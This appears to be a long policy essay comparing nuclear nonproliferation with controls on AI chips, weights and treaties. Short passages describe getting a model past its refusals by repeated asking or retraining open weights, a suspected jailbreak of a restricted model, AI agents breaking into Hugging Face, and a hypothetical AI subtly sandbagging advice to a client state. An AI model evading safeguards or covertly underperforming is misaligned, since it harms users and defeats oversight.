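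Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has suggested China might be able to buy the Blackwell generation in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced. If that is the policy, its purpose is to keep China a few years behind, whereas nuclear suppliers never planned to sell older weapons once newer ones existed.

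There is evidence that the controls are hurting China's AI industry, but also that they are being evaded. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". But according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

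Beijing is restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to make its companies use Chinese ones. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, though he speaks for the government that imposed the chip embargo. If he is wrong, the embargo will have helped create a second supplier that Washington can't control.

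### Weights, methods and people

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are much easier to move than chips. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having about a trillion weights. If each takes one byte, the file is about a terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, or someone could send it over a fast office internet connection, at a gigabit a second, in a little over two hours.

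A company can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data leaves the building where it keeps them. Cutting the speed by a factor of a thousand would stretch a two-hour copy to about three months, during which somebody might notice. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive. After one successful theft, the company cannot make the weights secret again, and the thief can make more copies or pass the file to an ally.

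A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, using a technique called distillation. The rival sends the model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can block accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, and a government can restrict use from abroad, as the United States did in 2026. Neither measure fully prevents distillation, because the developer has to answer customers to earn money and can't always tell who they are.

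Training methods are even harder to withhold. A few pages can describe a technique that halves the compute a model needs, and a second team may discover it independently. Secrecy can delay the spread of a method by months, or perhaps longer if it takes a lot of practical skill.

Governments can refuse visas to foreign researchers or forbid their own researchers to emigrate, but they can't stop another country from educating its own experts. Aligned AI would make controls on people even less effective, because a state that obtained a system capable of AI research would need fewer human experts.

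### Open release

Some developers publish their models' weights. Users can then run the models privately, adapt them to their own work and pay only for the compute. Outside researchers can also study them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, tests leading models for dangerous skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Anyone who has the weights can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's cyberattack tasks, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

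Open models soon match the best closed models. Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026 on a combined index of general capability. It had estimated a lag of three months the previous year.

For cyberattacks, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

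These figures don't show a clear trend. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, using a newer model and a different set of tests. Public tests could understate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Laboratories may also have better systems they haven't released.

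Even a gap of a year would be short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, and its success gave the weapon to only one more state. A published model is available to everyone with suitable chips, and a model well behind the leaders can still do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

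### Why a fixed limit on compute gets looser

Suppose a government decides that a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations is dangerous and requires a licence to use that much compute. Training methods then improve, so that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same capability. After three years they need only about 3.7 × 10²³ calculations, so the legal limit is 27 times too high. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year instead, the limit is 216 times too high after three years.

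*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of five to fourteen months. The estimate is based on how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, so the rate for a skill such as designing a pathogen could be quite different.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Too loose after one year | After two years | After three years |
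|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the range) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 5.3 times (fast end of the range) | 5.3 times | 28 times | 147 times |
| 6 times | 6 times | 36 times | 216 times |

The American limit on renting faces the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model from December 2025, took 4.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. If each of 750 rented chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, they could train such a model in about 170 days. After three years of threefold annual improvement, they could match it in about six days, or in less than one day at the sixfold rate.

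Officials could lower the limit every year, but a low enough limit would eventually cover ordinary businesses and universities.

Better methods help the leader too, so a fixed limit can preserve its lead over a rival even as both improve. That helps keep the rival from dominating, but it does much less to keep some group from making a pathogen, because the group doesn't need the best model.

### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

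Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, think AI is too different from nuclear technology for nonproliferation to work. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which can succeed only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. AI, they argue, has a much wider scope, lacks inputs governments can withhold, and affects power by degrees.

They argue that nuclear technology has one use of great political importance and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Even most military uses of AI are likely to be in areas such as logistics and maintenance. Denying a country AI therefore deprives it of many harmless uses and gives it a strong incentive to find another supplier.

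On inputs, they point to the smuggling of Nvidia chips and expect Chinese companies to eventually learn to make advanced chips. Better methods also make chips less important. In their view, export controls delay competitors for a limited time, and governments should decide how to use that time.

If AI's effects are gradual, it is hard to decide whom a cartel should exclude. Horowitz and Kahn add that few states will need a large stock of restricted chips if cheap open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. They acknowledge that a breakthrough to superintelligence might change this by giving its owner a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven.

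Hendrycks and colleagues reply that chips matter more than anything else. The leading companies spend most of their money on compute, and the amount used in training has a correlation of more than 95 per cent with a model's scores on standard tests. Some of that correlation may exist because newer models have both more compute and better methods. But chips also matter after training, because a state with stolen weights and few chips could run only a few copies of the model.

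Both sides could accept that frontier chips are a real bottleneck for now. They disagree more about what controlling those chips can achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, who would struggle to hide a large data centre. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the leading models within a year. Chip controls might therefore protect the public from small groups using a new AI skill for only a year or so after it first appears. They work better against a state that wants to run millions of copies of the newest system.

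### A copied system serves its new holder

Alignment makes a model more worth stealing, because a thief who retrains it can then rely on it. A government might hesitate to steal a system that could turn against it, and would get little use from one that often ignored instructions.

Misaligned AI would be dangerous even if only one responsible government had it. The danger from aligned AI depends on who controls it and what they want, so the number of controllers matters a great deal. If each of ten independent controllers had a 2 per cent chance in any year of using its system for a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one such attack that year would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With a hundred controllers it would be about 87 per cent. These numbers are invented, and deterrence would lower them for states, but a small risk per controller can still add up to near certainty if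 there are enough controllers.

More controllers also means more defenders, which the calculation leaves out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

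Defence is more promising for software than for biology. A company can send a fix to every user's computer as soon as its own AI finds the flaw, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

### Waltz against Sagan

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states could make the world more peaceful. He thought a state needs only a small force that can survive an attack to deter others from trying to conquer it. In his view, even a brutal ruler wants to stay alive and in power, and nuclear weapons make the consequences of a miscalculation obvious. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that each new owner and its neighbours had time to adjust.

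Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a 1995 book, replied that the armed forces that look after nuclear weapons don't always do what is best for the state. Officers often think war is likely and prefer to strike first. They follow fixed routines and hide embarrassing accidents. A new nuclear state may also have weak civilian control over its army, or may tempt an enemy to attack by leaving its weapons exposed.

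India and Pakistan gave both Waltz and Sagan some evidence. The two countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought each other in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. Waltz could point out that the fighting stayed limited. Sagan blamed the fighting on the Pakistani army's belief that its new weapons made the incursion safe.

Some features of aligned AI support Waltz's case for spread. Spread would prevent one controller from dominating everyone else, the main danger of a sole lead. Hidden copies of the weights would survive a surprise attack, even if the chips did not. Many countries could use their systems to find weaknesses in their own defences. An obedient system should also cause fewer of the technical accidents that worried Sagan.

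But Waltz's argument depends on a small arsenal being enough. A few surviving warheads can deter a superpower, while a country with a hundredth of its rival's chips may lose every contest that AI decides. AI has also not yet produced a weapon that a country could rely on to retaliate after an attack. Finally, Waltz wanted countries to have decades to adjust, but open models trail the leading ones by months.

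Sagan's argument about organisations applies well to aligned AI. An aligned system run by an intelligence service may obey the service instead of the elected government. It would carry out an officer's plan to strike first as faithfully as a cautious officer's plan. The threat of retaliation would also restrain hidden attackers and groups without territory less than it restrains nuclear states. Sagan's case is stronger for any AI skill that lets a small group kill many people, while Waltz's is stronger for general economic and defensive uses, where the worst outcome may be one country having all the capability.

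### What supply controls could still do

Withholding chips and guarding model weights could extend a sole leader's advantage by months or perhaps a few years. The countries left out would see this as the leader preserving its dominance, and some might try sabotage. The extra time is therefore valuable only if the leader uses it, for example to strengthen defences or negotiate limits while it still has something to offer.

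Two evenly matched rivals can't deny each other AI for long, but they share an interest in keeping its most dangerous capabilities from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite being enemies. The AI rivals could agree not to publish the weights of models above a set level of danger, and to control chip sales to third countries. Each would have to trust that the other's companies were complying, or inspect them.

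Once many actors have the weights of a model, nonproliferation has failed for everything that model can do. It could still apply to newer capabilities that only closed models have. Supply control for AI works only if governments treat it as a way to gain time, because it can't keep a capability scarce for decades the way nuclear supply controls kept the bomb scarce.

Governments can watch for two signs that even this is failing. One is that open models acquire a dangerous skill before defenders have prepared for it, which means the controls no longer delay the spread for long enough. The other is that countries import far more chips than their own data centres could use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures would make missing chips easier to notice.

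## Peaceful use in exchange for restraint

Countries have a strong reason to build a technology themselves when suppliers deny it to them. To weaken that reason, the nuclear powers offered help with civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. A leader in aligned AI could make a similar offer, sharing the use of its systems with countries that agreed not to build their own.

### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

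In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the knowledge of nuclear weapons held by a few nations would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the governments with nuclear material, including the Soviet Union, give some of it to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity in countries short of power. Material given to the agency could not be used in bombs. Eisenhower added that the plan could start small, without the worldwide inspection that had caused much trouble for the Baruch Plan.

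The superpowers never gave the resulting agency, the IAEA, a large share of their material. The trade took a firmer form in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office, four articles contain the bargain:

- Article II: states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, or to seek help in making them.
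- Article III: those states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and no member may supply them with such material, or the equipment to make it, except under safeguards.
- Article IV: every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help others develop it must do so.
- Article VI: every member will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament.

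The treaty counts only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear members could no longer make renewal depend on disarmament.

### How well each side kept its word

Members have mostly kept the promise not to build bombs. North Korea is the only state to have joined the treaty and later built nuclear weapons, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

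The record on civilian technology is mixed. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. But O'Keefe (2024) acknowledges in *Chips for Peace* that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's help has fallen short of its promises.

The five nuclear powers have the weakest record. The world total fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have arsenals, and the last treaty limiting the two largest has expired. Article VI has no deadline, so nobody can easily prove that a government has broken it.

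Members review the treaty about every five years. For the 2026 conference, diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, declined to put a draft to the members because he saw no consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important reason was that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

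That objection matters to the bargain because the sites were under IAEA safeguards, and a state that accepts inspection expects to be left alone in return. Many other states wanted the conference to record that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, so each side could accuse the other of breaking the bargain first.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue for this failure and for those of 2015 and 2022, and concludes that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) blames differences over disarmament and notes that members last agreed on a final document in 2010. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped from the draft a direct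 call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

### Why most states could afford it

States that gave up nuclear weapons lost almost no income, because warheads earn nothing, and they saved the cost of building them. They could still have nuclear electricity, because power stations run on low-enriched uranium that their owners can buy. The owners don't need to enrich uranium themselves or reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium.

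Klyman and Piliero think this separation made nonproliferation much easier. They overstate the separation when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France reprocesses fuel for its own power stations. Article IV doesn't forbid enrichment, and Iran has long claimed a right to it. But a state that chooses not to enrich loses no electricity, so a promise not to enrich is easy to make and keep.

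They argue that AI has no comparable dividing line, because a system that helps chemists develop a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. AI is also much more deeply involved in ordinary business than nuclear technology was. By their count, firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described one new model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The Indian company TCS plans to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries.

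Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg article *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The company has agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns AI data centres, $1.25 billion a month, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus.

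If AI raised yearly growth from 2 to 3 per cent, a country that gave it up altogether would have an economy about 9 per cent smaller after ten years than if it had used AI. No government would accept that for long. A country that used AI but agreed not to build advanced systems would lose much less, though it would still forgo the profits, some skilled jobs and control over the technology.

Such a bargain would divide the industry. Companies that rent out models might welcome it, since every country that stopped building its own would become a customer, much as reactor makers gained from Article IV. Nvidia would probably oppose it because it wants to sell chips to all those countries. National AI companies in the countries giving up development and businesses that rely on free, published models would probably oppose it too.

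### Whether a rule could draw the missing line

Governments might try to separate safe from dangerous AI by what people do with it. Anthropic tried this commercially in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic said it would send Fable 5 users' questions about cybersecurity or biology to a different model.

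Many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much, while the American government feared that someone had found a way round them. By Anthropic's account, the suspected trick was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Alignment would keep users from tricking a model into ignoring the company's wishes, but the company would still have to decide what to allow, because finding a flaw is the first step both in repairing it and in exploiting it.

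Limits on model size would loosen over time, as limits on training compute do. O'Keefe would instead test models for dangerous capabilities and leave models without them to national rules. This is a better criterion than size, but an ambitious state would have to forgo models with dangerous capabilities just as the most valuable systems began to have them.

A cap on a country's total compute has a less obvious problem. Using AI throughout an economy can take more calculation than training a model. Suppose ten million workers each have AI agents that generate a million tokens a day, a token being a word or part of one. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, and each weight takes about two calculations, the daily total is:

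10⁷ × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²⁴ calculations

In five days, the same chips could train a model using 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which Anthropic wants regulation to begin. The workload is hypothetical, but the chips needed for even a tenth of it could train such a model in fifty days. A cap low enough to prevent training would therefore also restrict ordinary use. Chips that run models can usually train them too, whereas a power reactor can't enrich its own fuel. O'Keefe suggests building limits into exported chips, but nobody yet knows how well these would withstand a determined government.

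The most workable arrangement is to let states use a system without possessing it. A supplier that hosts the model on chips it controls can set limits on its use, and an aligned system will keep to them. But a state that obtains the weights can remove those limits through further training.

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a forgotten precedent for this arrangement. It dealt with a similar problem by offering to share a technology's benefits without handing over the technology. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, but inspectors could not have told the devices apart from bombs. The treaty left the devices with the nuclear powers and promised other members the benefits, under international observation and at a price that excluded the cost of research. The service was never used.

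### Chips for Peace and other offers

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, modelled "Chips for Peace" on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The benefits might include subsidised use of models, reserved computing capacity, help adapting systems to local needs, or cash. A country that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

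Alignment would make the part of the first commitment that concerns loss of control unnecessary. Members would still need to stop their companies from helping terrorists. But alignment would weaken the motive for joining, as it would for a joint project, so the shared benefits would have to be enough for governments to join.

"Chips for Peace" has no equivalent of Article VI. The leading countries would accept safety rules but would not promise to reduce their lead, and O'Keefe admits that governments may regulate their own AI projects less strictly than they regulate companies. Hatz reports a common criticism that such clubs risk deepening the division between countries with the technology and those without. Critics have long said the same of the nuclear order, but the states it excluded could at least bring up the Article VI promise at every review conference.

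American policy has focused more on winning customers and keeping a lead. In July 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the government to offer other countries useful AI applications, partly so that they would want less advanced computing of their own. It also recommended safeguards to stop the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an earlier American rule that divided the world into close allies, embargoed countries and a large middle group, with different limits on chips and model weights. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

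### A country that rents its AI

A country of fifty million people with good universities and no advanced chip industry might promise not to train the most capable kind of model. In return, an American company would let the country use the company's best aligned system, but would keep the weights.

The country gets the newest system at once, without spending years and billions building an inferior one. Its hospitals, businesses and tax office can use it, and local engineers can adapt it to their needs. The country also avoids looking like a contender for AI dominance, so its rivals have less reason to sabotage its data centres.

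A country that accepts restraint in exchange for access to AI worries mainly that the supplier might cut it off. A nuclear power station can run for a year or more on one load of fuel, and its owner can store more, whereas hosted AI stops as soon as the supplier blocks access.

The country also can't be sure the system is working in its interest. The company, and perhaps the American government behind it, controls the system. If the country's ministers asked for advice on a trade dispute with Washington, the system might give them slightly worse advice than it could, and do so too skilfully for them to notice. The company might also learn a good deal from their questions.

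### What happened in June 2026

The danger of a cut-off became real on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Ghaffary and Eastland describe the order as requiring government permission before any foreigner could use the models. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

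National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the controls on these two models the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model. The government eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with it on standards for future models. Fable returned to general use, but News Anyway reports that Mythos came back only for a vetted group of American organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the preview of its new model to partners the administration had approved.

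The episode shows that an AI supplier's government can end foreign access within hours, for allies and enemies alike. It doesn't show that Washington would use access to blackmail a customer, since the stated worry was misuse. Fable had been out for less than two weeks, so few businesses can have depended on it, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Cutting a whole country off from every model after ten years of use would be far more damaging.

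If AI were reliably aligned, the government could no longer justify such an order by citing fear of a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, but it would still have the legal power to issue one. The order also deprived American customers of the models, and that loss might make a government hesitate. If a supplier learned to block one country at a time, that reason to hesitate would disappear.

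### Fuel banks and what an AI reserve would need

Buyers of nuclear fuel have a similar fear, so the IAEA owns a reserve for them in Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which can be made into fuel for a typical power reactor. The reserve is a modest version of Eisenhower's bank, but its uranium was bought commercially instead of coming from the superpowers' stockpiles. Donors gave $150 million, which the IAEA expects to last at least twenty years.

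The Arms Control Association (2015) lists four conditions a country must meet to draw on the bank. Its supply must have failed, it must be unable to buy fuel elsewhere, it must be complying with its safeguards agreement, and it must have paid the full cost of replacing what it takes. The bank is useful because a country in good standing with the inspectors can get fuel even if its usual supplier dislikes its government. Countries need not give up enrichment to qualify. The IAEA also requires the bank not to distort the commercial market. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had requested any fuel from the bank since it began operating in December 2019. The market may be reliable, or the bank may discourage cut-offs, but the guarantee remains untested.

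An AI reserve might consist of a recent model and enough chips to run it, kept in a neutral country. It would be far more expensive than the uranium, since one month of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would cover the cost of the fuel bank eight times. A stored model would also fall behind newer models within months, while uranium keeps for decades.

Models with published weights already provide a rough substitute. A country with its own chips could switch to one about four months behind the leaders, so a supplier that knew this would gain less by threatening to cut it off. But if the leading powers agreed to stop publishing the weights of capable models, countries that rent access would lose the fallback that makes renting safe.

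| What the buyer fears | What would help | Why the supplier might object |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of access | Three months' notice, as for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a reserve model | The buyer might seize the weights |
| Rationing when chips are scarce | Reserved chips on the buyer's territory | The buyer could use them for training |
| Advice that favours the supplier | A second system from a rival supplier | The rival would gain influence |

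The first two objections arise because, as O'Keefe points out, a country could take the shared chips or weights and then leave the agreement. Low-enriched fuel is safer to share because the buyer would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb. With AI, the guarantees that best protect the buyer also make it easier for the buyer to break its promise.

The nuclear bargain could therefore work for aligned AI only if it were changed so that countries kept full use of the technology but gave up building the most capable systems. It would work best with two rival suppliers, because a customer could check one system against the other and threaten to switch. But each supplier might demand exclusivity. A sole leader could offer the same access, but its customers could do little to make it keep its promises. If the weights of capable models were already widespread, only the newest models and large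 amounts of compute would be worth trading for.

The bargain would be failing if countries that rented their AI began acquiring enough chips to train their own replacements. Suppliers might also show that they had lost faith in the bargain by reserving their best systems for domestic organisations, as happened with Mythos 5.

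## Agreed limits between rivals and how they are checked

Countries that already have a dangerous technology may agree to limit how much each keeps, but each will want proof that the other is complying. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification that writers on AI often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons, while arms-control inspectors check that a rival is keeping to negotiated limits.

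An AI treaty would need two kinds of inspection at once. Two rival governments would be checking each other, and their inspectors would have to look inside private data centres that mostly do civilian work.

### Counting plutonium and counting warheads

IAEA accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. The operator of a plant measures all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and from time to time stops work to measure what is there. Inspectors recheck a random selection of items and then work out how much is missing:

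opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the total could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses seals to show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, cameras to record movements, and swabs to pick up dust from undeclared work. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium in usable form, it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, because a state could make the material into bomb parts within weeks. For low-enriched uranium, it allows a year.

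New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each government sent the other a list of the weapons at each of its bases, and reported movements between lists. Every missile and bomber had a unique serial number. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors arrived at short notice, learned how many warheads each missile at the base was supposed to carry, and chose one missile to check. The host's crew opened the missile's nose but kept a cover over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

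Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so a side could have more than 1,550 usable weapons and still comply. Panda and McKeon warn AI specialists that definitions like this one are irritating to negotiate but critical.

### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while Washington and Moscow talked. Moscow had offered to keep the limits for another year. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and by August Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

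In October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the situation "extremely dangerous". He also said future talks could not ignore British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France had announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Beijing has long insisted that the other two cut their arsenals substantially before it accepts any limit.

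### What the nuclear limits needed

New START and the treaties before it depended on four things:

- A countable object. A missile is large, comes out of a factory and remains one missile until somebody destroys it. For two decades American inspectors worked outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, while Russian inspectors checked what left an American plant in Utah.
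- A breach that shows before it matters. A few dozen hidden warheads would not have let either side escape retaliation. Loading hundreds of stored warheads onto missiles would have taken months, and the other side would probably have noticed in time to respond.
- Inspection that does not reveal too much. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe.
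- A gain for both sides. The historian Niall Ferguson recalls that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until its strategic forces had caught up with the American ones (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). By then each side was paying for an arms race that it could not expect to win.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed verification under three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with some preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation needed depends on what the treaty counts.

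### Counting chips

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to missiles that can be counted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and divides the work into three jobs for inspectors: keeping declared chips to permitted work, tracking new chips from the factory to the data centre, and finding undeclared chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips can be tracked because the supply chain is narrow. For example, only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. As a last resort, governments could halt production. They consider declared chips manageable too, because inspectors could insist on cutting power to a data centre if they could not tell what it was doing.

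Finding hidden chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. But it matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Other records could probably account for most of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, leaving about a million untraced.

A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers are unusually large for such a small building. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a cluster of 10,000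 to 100,000 chips. Their estimate for unhidden sites is based on a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on what the treaty forbids. Four of the eight proposals cap the number of calculations in one training run, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit if every chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

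| Ceiling on one training run | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ calculations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ calculations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations per training run is fairly easy to enforce because a violator would need a cluster that is hard to hide, but it permits much more capable models than a lower limit would. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would forbid far more, but a violator could reach it within a month on equipment that looks like part of a hospital.

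Declared chips pose a different danger because an operator can switch them to training. A state could expel the inspectors and use a large data centre to train a model past the 10²⁵ ceiling within days. Nuclear inspectors could usually count on months before a cheating state had a weapon.

Slower connections between chips might restore some of that time. Chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but can work in smaller, more separate groups when running a finished model for customers. Five of the eight proposals would therefore restrict the connections between chips, so that an owner would have to rebuild a data centre before using it for a large training run. The difference between a data centre restricted in this way and one built for training is the closest AI equivalent to the difference between a power reactor and an enrichment plant. But Koopmanschap and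 Barten note that developers are learning to train models over slow connections, which would reduce that difference.

### Checking training runs

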